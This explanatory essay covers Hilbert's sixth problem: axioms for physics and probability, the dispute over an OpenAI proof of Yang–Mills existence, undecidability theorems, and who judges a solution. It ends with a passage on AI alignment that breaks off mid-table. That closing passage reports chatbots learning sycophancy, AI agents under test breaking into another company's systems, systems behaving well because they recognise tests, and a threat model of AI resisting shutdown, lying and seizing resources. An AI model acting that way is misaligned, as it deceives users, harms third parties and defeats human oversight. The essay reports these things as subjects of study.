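Varying the fourteen potentials gives fourteen equations, ten for gravitation and four for electromagnetism. Hilbert's main theorem was that the second axiom forces four relations between these equations. Changing the four coordinates changes the potentials but not the physical situation, so the equations cannot determine all fourteen potentials. Hilbert concluded that the electromagnetic equations follow from the gravitational ones, and that electromagnetism is an effect of gravitation. This conclusion was too strong, because in some cases the gravitational equations hold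 and the electromagnetic ones do not.

To get definite equations, Hilbert wrote H as K + L, where K measures the curvature of space and time and L contains the matter. K leads to the equations of general relativity, which Einstein presented in their final form on 25 November, five days after Hilbert's lecture. Historians have argued about who had them first. Sauer thinks that Hilbert's printed proofs "in all probability" specified H, but that someone later cut out the passage that did so.

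In a theorem published in 1971, David Lovelock showed that a few axioms determine the equations of gravitation up to two constants. In four dimensions, if the equations come from an invariant action that contains only the gravitational potentials, and if they have no derivatives higher than the second, they must be Einstein's equations. The two constants are the strength of gravity and the cosmological constant, which describes a uniform tendency of space to expand or contract.

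There is no comparable theorem for matter. Hilbert left L open and followed the physicist Gustav Mie, who hoped to describe the electron as a smooth, concentrated lump of electromagnetic field. The right L would then explain why every electron has the same charge and mass. Nobody found such an L, and a decade later quantum mechanics described electrons in a different way. Physicists still use Hilbert's framework, but they choose L separately for each kind of matter to fit experiments. Hilbert had hoped that physics would become a science like geometry, as he wrote at the end of the note, and Sauer thinks he saw the note as the culmination of his axiomatic work in physics.

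### Quantum mechanics

Hilbert also took part in the first attempt to axiomatize quantum mechanics, in a 1927 paper with Lothar Nordheim and John von Neumann. Von Neumann's book of 1932 became the standard treatment. In simplified form, its axioms are:

1. Every physical system has a Hilbert space, a space of arrows with lengths and angles, in which one can multiply arrows by complex numbers. It may have infinitely many dimensions. An arrow ψ of length 1 describes the state of the system.
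2. Every measurable quantity corresponds to a complete set of perpendicular directions in this space, each labelled with a possible result.
3. The probability of the result that belongs to the direction e is |⟨e, ψ⟩|², the squared length of the shadow that ψ casts on e. This is the Born rule.
4. Between measurements, ψ turns smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation.
5. When someone measures a quantity, ψ jumps to the direction that belongs to the result.

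The state vector ψ has length 1, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared lengths of its projections onto a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to 1, and the Born rule gives valid probabilities. Von Neumann wanted to derive the rule from simpler assumptions. But he assumed that the average of a sum of quantities equals the sum of their averages, even when the quantities can't be measured together. Grete Hermann criticized this assumption in 1935, as did John Bell in 1966.

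The American mathematician Andrew Gleason needed much less in 1957. He gave each direction e a number f(e) ≥ 0 and assumed only that the numbers in every complete set of perpendicular directions add up to 1. If the space has at least three dimensions, he proved, then

f(e) = p₁ |⟨e, ψ₁⟩|² + p₂ |⟨e, ψ₂⟩|² + …

for some states ψ₁, ψ₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1. This is the Born rule for a system whose state is ψ₁ with probability p₁, ψ₂ with probability p₂ and so on. If f(e) = 1 for some direction, then only one state occurs and the formula is exactly the third axiom, which is therefore partly redundant.

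Gleason's theorem fails in two dimensions. For example, f could be 1 on every line in a plane at an angle from 0 up to 90 degrees, and 0 on every line from 90 up to 180 degrees. The values on any two perpendicular lines then add up to 1, as required, but f jumps at 90 degrees, whereas the Born rule varies smoothly. This is possible because each line in the plane belongs to only one perpendicular pair. In three dimensions, each line belongs to infinitely many sets of three perpendicular lines, and Gleason's hardest step was to show that the links between these sets force f to be continuous.

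It follows that f cannot take only the values 0 and 1 in three dimensions. If it did, continuity would make it constant, and three equal numbers, each 0 or 1, cannot add up to 1. So the results of all possible measurements cannot exist in advance if each result is independent of what else one measures at the same time. Physicists who believe in predetermined results, such as followers of David Bohm, reject that independence. Gleason's theorem does not refute them, because its derivation of the Born rule depends on that independence.

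In Kolmogorov's probability space, any two events have an intersection, the event that both happen, but in quantum mechanics, events represented by two directions at an angle of 45 degrees have no intersection, because no measurement tests both. Gleason's theorem determines which probabilities are possible under this restriction.

Von Neumann's axioms do not specify what counts as a measurement, so it is unclear when the fifth axiom applies instead of the fourth. A measuring device consists of atoms, so the fourth axiom ought to apply to it too. People have proposed dropping the fifth axiom, changing the fourth, or treating ψ as a description of someone's knowledge, but they have not agreed. The axioms also leave open which Hilbert space and which form of the Schrödinger equation describe a particular atom, much as Kolmogorov left the choice of probabilities open. But examples are easy to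 find here, including the hydrogen atom, which physicists can solve exactly.

### Quantum fields

Particles can turn into other particles when they collide at high speeds, so a theory that combines quantum mechanics with special relativity cannot assume a fixed number of them. Quantum field theory instead describes fields that fill space and time, and treats particles as excitations of those fields. Physicists used it successfully from the late 1940s, although its calculations produced infinite quantities that they had to subtract by hand.

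In the 1950s the American mathematical physicist Arthur Wightman stated what a quantum field has to be, if there is one. His axioms are roughly these:

- **States.** The states form a Hilbert space on which the symmetries of special relativity act.
- **Energy.** Energy is never negative, and there is exactly one state, the vacuum, that looks the same to every observer.
- **Fields.** A field has no definite value at a single point, but its average over a small region of space and time is an operation on states. Such operations, applied to the vacuum, produce or approximate every state.
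- **Relativity.** When an observer changes position or speed, the field changes by a fixed rule.
- **Locality.** What one does in one region has no effect on measurements in another region if light could not travel between the two.

These axioms have consequences that experimenters can check. They imply that every possible process has a counterpart in which antiparticles replace particles, left and right change places, and time runs backwards. A particle and its antiparticle must therefore have exactly the same mass. The axioms also imply a theorem that connects a particle's spin with its behaviour in groups. This theorem explains why two electrons cannot occupy the same state, which gives atoms their structure.

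The axioms are also consistent, because the free field satisfies all of them in four-dimensional spacetime. But the particles of a free field pass through each other without any effect, whereas real particles interact. The axioms can describe real particles only if some interacting field in four dimensions also satisfies them, and consistency does not guarantee that.

Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader found a way to turn the search for such fields into a problem about probability in 1973 and 1975. If one replaces time by an imaginary number, it behaves like another direction of space, and the quantum field becomes a random function φ. For the simplest interacting field, the probability of φ is proportional to exp(−S), where

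S = ∫ (½|∇φ|² + ½m²φ² + λφ⁴) dx

and λ is the strength of the interaction. On a finite grid with spacing a, this is an ordinary probability space of the kind Kolmogorov defined. The task is to let the grid grow and a shrink to 0, and to show that the averages converge to something that satisfies a list of conditions. Osterwalder and Schrader proved that one can then recover a field that obeys Wightman's axioms.

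The number of dimensions d matters because the interaction at distance a has an effective strength of λa^(4−d). In two and three dimensions this goes to zero with a, so at very short distances the field is almost free and one can control how far it departs from a free field. Some terms still become infinite, because the average of φ² grows like log(1/a) in two dimensions and 1/a in three, and one has to subtract them in S. In four dimensions the factor a^(4−d) is 1, so it does not weaken the interaction at short distances.

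| Dimensions of space and time | The field with λφ⁴ |
|---|---|
| Two | James Glimm and Arthur Jaffe constructed it around 1970 |
| Three | Several groups completed the construction by 1976 |
| Four | Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved in 2021 that the limits from a grid are free |
| Five or more | Aizenman and Jürg Fröhlich proved in the early 1980s that the limits are free |

Wightman surveyed the sixth problem in 1976 for a volume on Hilbert's problems. He focused mostly on quantum mechanics and quantum field theory, and treated the problem as a programme still under way. Quantum field theory then had axioms and theorems, but its interacting examples were new and existed only in two and three spacetime dimensions, rather than the four of the real world.

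### The Yang–Mills problem

The best candidates in four dimensions are Yang–Mills theories. They generalize electromagnetism, and one of them describes the strong force that holds atomic nuclei together. In 1973, David Gross, Frank Wilczek and David Politzer discovered that their interaction weakens at short distances a, roughly like 1/log(1/a). This should provide the control that λφ⁴ lacks in four dimensions. *Formalization of QFT* (2026) reports that the theory is widely believed to have a rigorous construction, and that there are strong physical and computational arguments that it is not free.

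The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its Millennium Prize Problems, and Jaffe and Edward Witten wrote the official description. One has to prove two things for each of a large family of symmetry groups:

1. **Existence.** There is a Yang–Mills theory in unbounded four-dimensional space that is not free and satisfies axioms at least as strong as Wightman's or Osterwalder and Schrader's.
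2. **Mass gap.** There is a number Δ > 0 such that every state other than the vacuum has at least energy Δ. The lightest particle then has a positive mass, although the waves of the classical theory travel at the speed of light, as massless particles do.

When Jaffe and Witten wrote the description of the Yang–Mills problem, they did "not know any non-trivial relativistic field theory" in four dimensions that satisfied any reasonable axioms. Tadeusz Balaban had come furthest. In the 1980s he controlled Yang–Mills theory on ever finer grids in a periodic box, but he did not reach unbounded space.

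On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, with and without quarks. The announcement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, dates the first written proof to 9 September and the complete Lean version to 16 October. Gross led a group of five physicists, including Jaffe, that examined the material. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the five declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, after checking that the statement proved in about a million lines of Lean corresponds to the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. The proof builds on Balaban's work. Witten called it a "very important milestone" but thought a proof of the mass gap was "pretty far off", since there is nothing like Balaban's work to start from.

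The mathematical physicist Peter Woit of Columbia University, who wrote *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, thinks the result does not even count as the existence half. His argument in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* concerns the kind of limit OpenAI used. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … does not converge, but because its terms stay between 0 and 1, it has a subsequence that does. Similarly, if the averages of a field stay bounded as the grid becomes finer, they converge along some sequence of grids. This is called a compactness argument. It proves that at least one limit exists, but another choice of grids could lead to a different one, and the limit's properties need separate proofs.

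*SU(2) Yang-Mills* (2026), a preprint on criteria for such limits, describes some of these further requirements. For example, a square grid looks the same only after quarter turns, so one has to prove that the limit looks the same after every rotation. A mass gap requires correlations to die away with distance at a definite rate, which bounds on the grid theory do not establish. One also has to prove that the limit is not just a free field described in a complicated way.

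In their description, Jaffe and Witten "specifically exclude weak-existence (compactness)" unless one also establishes properties of the limit, "such as the existence of a mass gap and the axioms". Woit argues that OpenAI has established neither the mass gap nor anything comparable. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that OpenAI's paper leaves open both the mass gap and whether the limit in unbounded space is unique. But Jaffe helped write the exclusion and belongs to the group that accepted the proof, so the group is unlikely to have overlooked it. The dispute is therefore about how many properties of the limit one has to prove before it counts as Yang–Mills theory.

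The written proof became public in late November, and Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* calls the group's assessments of the parts with quarks highly incomplete. He also objects to OpenAI's claim to have constructed a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of all known particles, because the construction lacks the Higgs field, which gives many of those particles their mass. Separately, Levent Alpöge and Ethan Sussman say they have an existence proof in four dimensions, but nobody has checked its tens of thousands of pages.

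The Yang–Mills problem as a whole remains unsolved, since nobody claims to have proved the mass gap. If the existence proof is correct, it provides the first interacting theory in four dimensions that satisfies Wightman's axioms, about seventy years after he formulated them.

Physicists derive predictions from Yang–Mills theories by methods that fall short of proof, and they have tested those predictions to great accuracy. In *Axioms for physical reasoning*, Douglas (2026) points out that most results in theoretical physics rest on arguments of this kind. Douglas, who also belongs to the group that examined OpenAI's proof, set out to codify in Lean one such result, the solution that Nathan Seiberg and Witten found in 1994 for a relative of Yang–Mills theory. Writing trusted steps down as explicit axioms does not prove them, but it shows which conclusions depend on which steps.

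### Questions that axioms cannot settle

Even a perfect axiom system would not make possible the complete survey of its consequences that Hilbert wanted. Newton da Costa and Francisco Doria proved in 1991 that no algorithm can decide, for every system in classical mechanics, whether its motion is chaotic.

Their proof starts with equations such as x³ + y³ = z² + 7. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation of this kind, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. One can translate the question into ordinary functions, because sin²(πx) is 0 exactly when x is a whole number. The equation p(x) = 0 therefore has a whole-number solution exactly when

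p(x)² + sin²(πx) = 0

has a solution among all real numbers, and the same works with more variables. Building on a theorem of Daniel Richardson, da Costa and Doria wrote down for each polynomial a formula θ whose value is 1 if there is a solution and 0 if there is none. They then combined the energy functions of a chaotic system and a regular one:

H = θ H_chaotic + (1 − θ) H_regular.

The motion is chaotic exactly when the polynomial equation has a solution. An algorithm that could determine from the formula for H whether the motion is chaotic could therefore determine whether any such equation has a solution, which no algorithm can do. By a related argument, for any consistent and sufficiently strong axiom system, there are formulas H for which the axioms prove neither that the motion is chaotic nor that it isn't.

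One can object that H always describes one of two systems that we understand completely. The difficulty is working out which one the formula refers to, so the result is more about formulas than about motion.

The spectral gap result that Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf published in 2015 is harder to dismiss in this way. They considered a square grid of atoms in which neighbours interact by the same rule everywhere. The material has a gap if the difference between its lowest energy and the next one stays above some fixed positive amount as the grid grows. The gap affects how a material behaves at low temperatures, and the mass gap in Yang–Mills theory is a quantity of the same kind.

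For each computer program, Cubitt and his co-authors found an interaction rule such that the grid's lowest-energy state contains a record of the program running, step by step, in patterns of every size. If the program stops, the energy changes in every region large enough to contain the whole run. They designed the rest of the rule so that this change determines whether there is a gap. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, so no algorithm can decide for every material whether it has a gap. Here, too, a given axiom system cannot settle some particular cases.

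The materials are highly artificial, since each atom needs an enormous number of possible states. The theorem is also about infinite grids, and a computer can in principle calculate the energies of any finite sample. But the argument matters in practice because physicists often simulate small grids and extrapolate. In these materials the energies can follow one pattern up to some huge size and then change abruptly, and no algorithm can calculate in advance at what size this will happen.

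None of this implies that the mass gap is undecidable. Cubitt, Pérez-García and Wolf's theorem shows that no single method can determine whether each material in an infinite family has a spectral gap. But Yang–Mills theory with a given symmetry group is one case, and a proof specific to that case might still settle it.

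## Who decides whether the sixth problem is solved?

Nobody has the authority to decide whether the sixth problem is solved. Hilbert described what a solution to any problem should look like, but he did not say what would complete the sixth or who would judge it. Since 2025, mathematicians, universities and journalists have given different verdicts, mainly because they have different questions in mind.

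### The verdicts

Deng, Hani and Ma themselves made a qualified claim. In the abstract of their 2025 preprint, they write that they resolve the sixth problem "as it pertains to the program" of getting from Newton's laws to the equations of fluids through the Boltzmann equation. They go a little further in the introduction, where they treat the axioms of probability as settled, call the route from atoms through the Boltzmann equation to fluids "Hilbert's program", and say they will complete it. The name is unfortunate, because it usually refers to Hilbert's later attempt to prove that mathematics is consistent.

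The International Mathematical Union, which awards the Fields Medals, was more reserved. Its short citation for Deng, on the page *Fields Medals 2026* (2026), credits him with "the rigorous derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics for rarefied gases". It mentions neither Hilbert nor the fluid equations. *The Fields Medals 2026* (Freiberger, 2026) quotes a longer citation, which describes the work as "a leap forward in a centuries-long quest" to derive the laws of physics from first principles. This wording suggests that the quest has not ended.

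Deng's university gave differing verdicts on a single page. *UChicago Prof. Yu Deng receives Fields Medal, highest honor in mathematics* (Searcy, 2026) refers without qualification to Deng's "eventual resolution to Hilbert's sixth problem", but later concludes that the problem was resolved "at least in this specific case". The university's president says that Deng solved a problem that had puzzled generations of scholars. The chair of the mathematics department said more cautiously that the work resolves "a fundamental problem in mathematical physics that goes back to Hilbert".

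Headline writers dropped the qualifications. The University of Chicago's list of press coverage (2026) includes a BBC headline about two Chinese winners honoured "for solving century-old problems". Live Science ran Jack Murtagh's article on the 2025 preprint under the headline *Mathematicians just solved a 125-year-old problem, uniting 3 theories in physics*. In the article, Murtagh writes only that the preprint "claims to have cracked one of these goals", and he doubts that mathematical physicists could ever know whether they had resolved the broad problem.

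Two Chinese outlets did specify which part of the problem Deng and his collaborators resolved. ECNS's *Two Chinese mathematicians win 2026 Fields Medal* (2026) calls it "a core branch", and Global Times' *Two Chinese mathematicians win Fields Medals alongside US and Canadian laureates* (2026) calls it "the narrow formulation", a phrase it credits to another outlet, The Paper. But both then describe the achievement as a complete link between particles and the "macroscopic Boltzmann equation". The Boltzmann equation belongs to the middle level, between particles and fluids, so the link they describe does not reach the fluid level.

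Freiberger ends her article with "Perhaps the sixth can be considered ticked off". Shortly before, she reports Deng's opinion that we are nowhere near axiomatizing all of physics and that "the only thing we can do is look at specific problems."

Most of these statements are compatible, since someone can solve one part of a problem without being close to solving the rest. Peer review doesn't settle which part Hilbert meant. The referees of the *Annals of Mathematics* had to judge whether the 2024 proof is correct, and the paper's title doesn't mention Hilbert.

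Lists of the 23 problems often split the sixth in two. Problem 6a is the axiomatic treatment of probability, in Gorban's words "with limit theorems for the foundation of statistical physics", and 6b is the limit from atoms to continua. The lists mark 6a as resolved in 1933, by Kolmogorov's axioms, and the status of 6b as dependent on interpretation. But Kolmogorov's axioms cover only the first half of 6a. The theorems that connect probability with gases came much later and are the same ones that people cite for 6b. The split also leaves out Hilbert's main request, since neither half includes axioms for mechanics, electromagnetism or quantum fields.

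### How the problem became a question about fluids

One reason for the narrow reading is a small historical mistake. Hilbert's published address contains both the broad request to axiomatize physics and the two concrete tasks, and after stating the tasks he returns to the general method of choosing axioms. But Deng, Hani and Ma write that he specified the two tasks in a follow-up article, and Freiberger writes that he "later went on to be more precise", which suggests that he began with a broad request and then settled for a smaller one.

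Over the years, people have described the problem in terms of whatever they were working on. For Wightman in 1976 it was mostly about quantum theory. In 2018 the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society* devoted an issue to it, with papers on quantum probability, the fluid limit, a possible theory of quantum gravity and the management of oil reservoirs. In his introduction to the issue, Gorban writes that the mathematical content of the problem changes with time, as is natural for a programmatic call. He quotes another contributor, Luigi Accardi, who thinks quantum theory split the problem into three questions:

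1. Axiomatize classical probability.
2. Axiomatize quantum probability.
3. Clarify how the two are connected.

None of the three concerns fluids. Someone who keeps score by Accardi's list would hardly have noticed the theorems of 2024 and 2025.

By July 2026 the press usually gave the fluid version of the problem. Quanta Magazine's *Amid Life's Chaos, a Meticulous Mathematician Finds Stability* (2026) described Hilbert's sixth problem as a question about "bridging microscopic and macroscopic descriptions of gases". In November Deng, Jiang and Wu opened their paper on short-range forces by stating that the problem "aimed to rigorously derive fluid equations", such as the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations, from the behaviour of atoms. They add that Deng, Hani and Ma completed it "for the hard sphere case". Their account omits the qualification in the 2025 abstract and does not mention probability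 or axioms.

The sentence is wrong about what Hilbert wrote. He put probability and mechanics first, he asked for axioms, and he named neither the Euler nor the Navier–Stokes equations. But it is a fair reading of his second task, because fluids are the obvious example of continua and he wanted someone to work out the limit from atoms to continua.

The same opening treats Boltzmann's theory as an intermediate step, an idea that is harder to find in Hilbert's text. *On particles and waves* (2026) distinguishes the "Hilbert–Grad approach", which goes through the Boltzmann equation, from "Morrey's program", which connects particles and fluids directly. Hilbert's sentence about limits fits both routes equally well, although the names suggest that he chose the first.

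I think the November sentence is a convention among specialists, who have to introduce a long technical paper in a few lines to readers who know the background. Deng's remark to Freiberger four months earlier shows that he doesn't think physics is nearly axiomatized, so he is presumably using "Hilbert's sixth problem" as a short name for the part he works on. Isabelle Gallagher, who has worked on that part for years, said after a 2016 workshop on the problem that its statement is "so broad that it can be studied from a multitude of angles".

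The convention can still mislead outsiders who take the short name literally, and it doesn't set a definite end point. If the problem is complete "for the hard sphere case", it is presumably incomplete for every other kind of particle. Deng, Jiang and Wu divide the problem into two limits, from particles to the Boltzmann equation and from there to fluids, and they prove the first for repulsive particles.

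### What Hilbert required of a solution

In the same address, before presenting any of the problems, Hilbert explained what he expected of a solution. It must be possible to establish the solution's correctness in a finite number of steps, starting from a finite number of hypotheses. The hypotheses must be implied in the statement of the problem and "exactly formulated".

The long-time theorem satisfies most of this. Its hypotheses are exact, and its proof is finite, if long. But nothing Hilbert wrote implies those hypotheses. Other people chose hard balls, a fixed collision rate, independence at the start and a smooth Boltzmann solution over the following century. Different choices would have led to a different theorem, and Hilbert's text gives no way to decide which theorem is the solution.

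One response, from Corry, is that the standard doesn't apply to the sixth problem because the problem is a general task. Hilbert's address contains some evidence against this. In the twenty-third problem, on the calculus of variations, which he published but did not present in Paris, Hilbert writes that he has so far generally mentioned problems "as definite and special as possible" and will close with a general one. He gave no such warning about the sixth. Still, "generally" leaves room for exceptions, and Corry is surely right that no finite proof could complete the headline request.

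Another passage in the address suggests a better way to connect the two. Hilbert objected to the view that only arithmetic and analysis allow complete rigour. He thought that whenever mathematical ideas come up in geometry or physics, mathematicians should investigate the principles behind them and give them a simple and complete system of axioms, so that people can reason with them as exactly as with numbers. On this view, a large part of the sixth problem is to produce the exact hypotheses that a solution of any other problem in physics would need. We can then use his standard for solutions to check whether a theorem follows from the hypotheses, but not whether they are the right ones.

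By 1927 Hilbert had another standard for that choice. Gorban recounts that Hilbert, von Neumann and Nordheim, in their joint paper on quantum mechanics, set the goal of formulating the physical requirements so clearly that "the mathematical model becomes uniquely determined by them". They also divided a physical theory into physical axioms, mathematical machinery and physical interpretation, and wanted these kept sharply apart.

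By this test, the best results in physics are Lovelock's theorem, which determines the equations of gravitation up to two constants, and Lieb and Yngvason's axioms, which determine entropy up to the choice of unit and zero. Neither is among the results that made headlines. Kolmogorov's axioms fail the test, read strictly, because they are designed to allow a different probability for every coin and die. The theorems about gases aren't meant to meet it, since they start with a model and derive its consequences.

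### Carnap's four tests

The German-American philosopher Rudolf Carnap studied the step from a vague notion to an exact one in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called it explication. His examples include the replacement of "warm" by temperature, and of the everyday word "fish", which used to cover whales, by the zoologists' narrower concept. He proposed four tests for the new concept:

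1. **Similarity.** One can use it in most of the cases where people used the old one. Considerable differences are allowed.
2. **Exactness.** There are exact rules for its use, which connect it to other scientific concepts.
3. **Fruitfulness.** It helps people to state many general laws or theorems.
4. **Simplicity.** It is as simple as the other three tests permit.

Carnap thought that because an explication replaces a vague notion, one cannot strictly ask whether it is right or wrong, only whether it is satisfactory and whether it is better than another.

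Kolmogorov's axioms do very well. They agree with how people already calculated with coins, dice and insurance tables, and they define events, which Bohlmann had left unexplained, as sets. They depart from ordinary usage where it led to trouble, as it did with Bertrand's two points on a sphere. The axioms are few and exact, and most of modern probability rests on them. Von Mises's collectives stayed closer to the idea of long-run frequency but led to fewer theorems.

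However, Carnap would not have accepted the axioms as a complete explication of probability. He thought the word covered two notions, the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis and the long-run relative frequency of an event. He also distinguished between formalizing a concept by axioms and interpreting it. For example, if P(A) is the area of a region A inside a square of area 1, P satisfies all six of Kolmogorov's axioms, although nothing about the square is uncertain. P becomes a probability through its connection with evidence or frequencies, which Kolmogorov left to his two pages on applications. So whether 6a is solved depends on whether one wanted only the axioms or also their interpretation.

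### What Grad made exact

Hilbert referred vaguely to "limiting processes" that lead from atoms to continua. According to Deng, Hani and Ma, it took some time to turn even the first step, from particles to the Boltzmann equation, into a concrete mathematical question. They credit Grad with doing so by specifying how the number of balls N must grow as their diameter ε shrinks.

To see what Grad decided, suppose that N = ε^(−a) for some number a, in a three-dimensional box of side 1. The collision rate is Nε² = ε^(2−a), and the volume fraction is about half of Nε³ = ε^(3−a). Each value of a gives a different limit:

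| a | Collision rate | Volume fraction | What one expects in the limit | What mathematicians have proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Goes to 0 | Goes to 0 | Balls that drift without colliding | This case is straightforward |
| 2 | Stays fixed | Goes to 0 | The Boltzmann equation | It holds as long as its solution is smooth |
| Between 2 and 3 | Goes to infinity | Goes to 0 | The Euler equations of an ideal gas | Only cases in which the collision rate grows more slowly than any power of 1/ε |
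| 3 | Goes to infinity | Stays fixed | The Euler equations of a dense fluid | Smooth flows, after adding noise and altering the kinetic energy |

All four rows are "limiting processes" that begin with atoms, and nobody could have proved or refuted what Hilbert asked for without first choosing one. Grad chose a = 2, but the question still wasn't fully definite, because one also has to specify how the balls start, in what sense the densities converge, and for how long. Lanford was the first to specify all three, in 1975.

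Grad's choice passes Carnap's tests if the vague notion is a gas as Boltzmann imagined it. Boltzmann ignored the size of the molecules but counted their collisions, and the limit with a = 2 makes these two assumptions consistent. The limit is simple, since it is a single relation between N and ε. It has also been very fruitful, leading to Lanford's theorem, the theorem's extension to long times and other forces, and a precise answer to Loschmidt's objection.

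If the vague notion is "the laws of motion of continua", a = 2 does much worse on similarity, because air resembles such a gas and water doesn't. The last row of the table matches water better, but so far it has been less fruitful, because no one has proved the result for Newton's laws alone. I think this explains much of the disagreement about whether 6b is solved. People who say yes have accepted Grad's version of the question, together with the later step to fluids, because that is the version mathematicians could make progress on.

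This is a reasonable way to choose a research question, but a risky way to judge whether someone has answered the original one. A version that is easy to make progress on will tend to seem more fruitful, and its success then makes the other versions seem less like the original problem.

### Problems with official wording

The seven Millennium Prize Problems show what it would take to avoid this. The Clay Mathematics Institute commissioned an expert to write an official description of each one. Charles Fefferman described the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, and Enrico Bombieri described the Riemann hypothesis, according to the contents of the institute's book, *The Millennium Prize Problems*.

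The institute also decides who has solved one. Its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, revised in September 2018, do not allow anyone to submit a solution directly. The author has to publish it in a qualifying journal or other outlet, and at least two years must then pass before it can win. The solution must also satisfactorily answer the question and have gained general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide, "as determined in the sole discretion of CMI" (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2022). The institute does not have to explain its decision to the people whose solutions it evaluates.

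This procedure is slow and somewhat opaque, but it settles who decides whether a problem is solved. Hilbert's problems have no similar procedure, so a mathematician who announces a solution of the sixth can choose which version of the problem to address, and readers can reject that choice.

Official wording doesn't remove every dispute, as the argument over one clause of the Yang–Mills description shows. An exact statement can also allow an answer that many people didn't have in mind. The Navier–Stokes description, for example, allows an outside force in two of its four statements. Fefferman's description is an explication of an older, vaguer question about whether fluids can blow up, and one can criticize it on the same four grounds.

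Someone could write a description today of what would count as solving problem 6b. They would have to say whether the particles may attract one another, whether the fluid may be as dense as water, whether adding noise is allowed, and whether the derivation must continue after a shock forms. The theorems of 2024 and 2025 would be a full solution under some of these descriptions and a special case under others.

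## How have researchers divided the goal of solving AI alignment?

AI alignment is the goal of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Like the sixth problem, it has no official criterion for when it is solved. Researchers have split it into smaller questions in at least four ways, each with its own idea of progress.

The difficulty starts with how developers make AI systems. They train a chatbot instead of writing its behaviour rule by rule. In training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the system until its answers score well, either against examples or with a grader. The system learns whatever raises the score, which may differ from what the developers wanted. If people grade a chatbot's answers, for instance, it can learn to agree with what they already believe, because people tend to give agreement high marks. Researchers call this sycophancy.

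AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers by themselves, can do much more harm than a flattering chatbot usually does. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* mentions this hack in connection with a recent series of security incidents involving misaligned agents. Alignment is also hard to check, because a system may behave well in a test because it recognizes the test, and people can't easily judge work they don't understand.

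### What would count as solving it?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* gives a definition for superintelligent AI, meaning AI that is vastly better than any human expert at nearly every mental task. Someone has solved the problem, in his sense, if four things are true:

1. **Safety.** There has been no loss of control to AI.
2. **Benefits.** Some people have access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, such as faster medical research.
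3. **Creation.** They have built superintelligent AI agents.
4. **Elicitation.** They can safely get these agents to do their best work on the tasks that bring the main benefits.

Carlsmith defines a loss of control as AI systems seeking power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, on such a scale that they end up dominating the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. The systems might resist being switched off, lie about what they can do, or collect money and computers for themselves. He doesn't count a case where a doomsday cult builds an AI system to destroy the world and the system obeys, because someone intended that outcome. He also doesn't count power that people hand over voluntarily.

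The definition leaves two other ways not to fail. We avoid the problem if we don't build superintelligent agents, and so far we haven't. We handle it if we build them but can use them safely only for limited tasks, such as mathematical research. Either way, we might still get the main benefits by other means, such as many fast AI systems only slightly better than people. Carlsmith would also accept safety without the benefits if necessary.

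Carlsmith considers five stricter standards and decides not to require any of them:

| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Safety at all scales | We could safely go on to build the most powerful AI that is possible |
| Fully competitive safety | We could do so while keeping pace with extremely reckless developers |
| Permanent safety | No loss of control ever happens |
| Near-term safety | No loss of control happens in, say, the first few decades after the first superintelligence |
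| Complete alignment | The AI shares all the values that we would hold after ideal reflection |

Carlsmith accepts that one company could solve the problem while a competitor's AI is already out of control, and that the world could lose control soon afterwards. He thinks aligning a superintelligence is a different task from deciding what to do with it, and that the first people to have safe superintelligent help could use it to work on the stricter standards.

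Whether this is enough depends largely on how well limits on the AI would hold. An older line of argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that nothing can contain a superintelligent AI with long-term goals, whether by restricting what it can do, training it to follow rules such as "don't lie", or correcting it later. The second is that slightly wrong goals, pursued without limit, would make the future worthless. If both are true, only complete alignment is safe. Carlsmith assumes neither. His definition doesn't require the AI to have good motives, since restrictions on its options may be part of what keeps it safe.

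In July 2023, when there was no agreed definition of solving alignment, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years" and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) explains that the plan was to build a trustworthy AI system that does alignment research about as well as a human, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. A footnote to the announcement added that solving the problem includes convincing the machine learning and safety community that it has been solved. This resembles the Clay institute's rule that mathematicians must generally accept a solution, but OpenAI had no official problem statement or waiting period.

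The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised computing power. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the plan could have worked.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful AI, and the limits could rise as safeguards improve. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. The proposal gives no date for solving alignment.

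OpenAI suggests comparing models by perplexity, among other measures. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Under this proposal, people can judge whether the next step is safe without agreeing on what the last step would be. OpenAI also considers alignment insufficient by itself, warning that even a system designed to act as people intend could be hard to control if it far exceeded their understanding.

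The table compares four ways of dividing the goal. People disagree about whether achieving all the pieces in any of these divisions would achieve the whole goal.

| Division | Example of one piece | What counts as progress |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of open problems | Train a system when people can check only a few of its actions | A method that works in an experiment, or a theorem |
| Sources of harm | Stop AI that knowingly acts against its developer's intentions | Defences that hold when testers attack them |
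| Steps of a safety argument | Show that a system good at debating is also honest | Evidence or a proof that supports the step |
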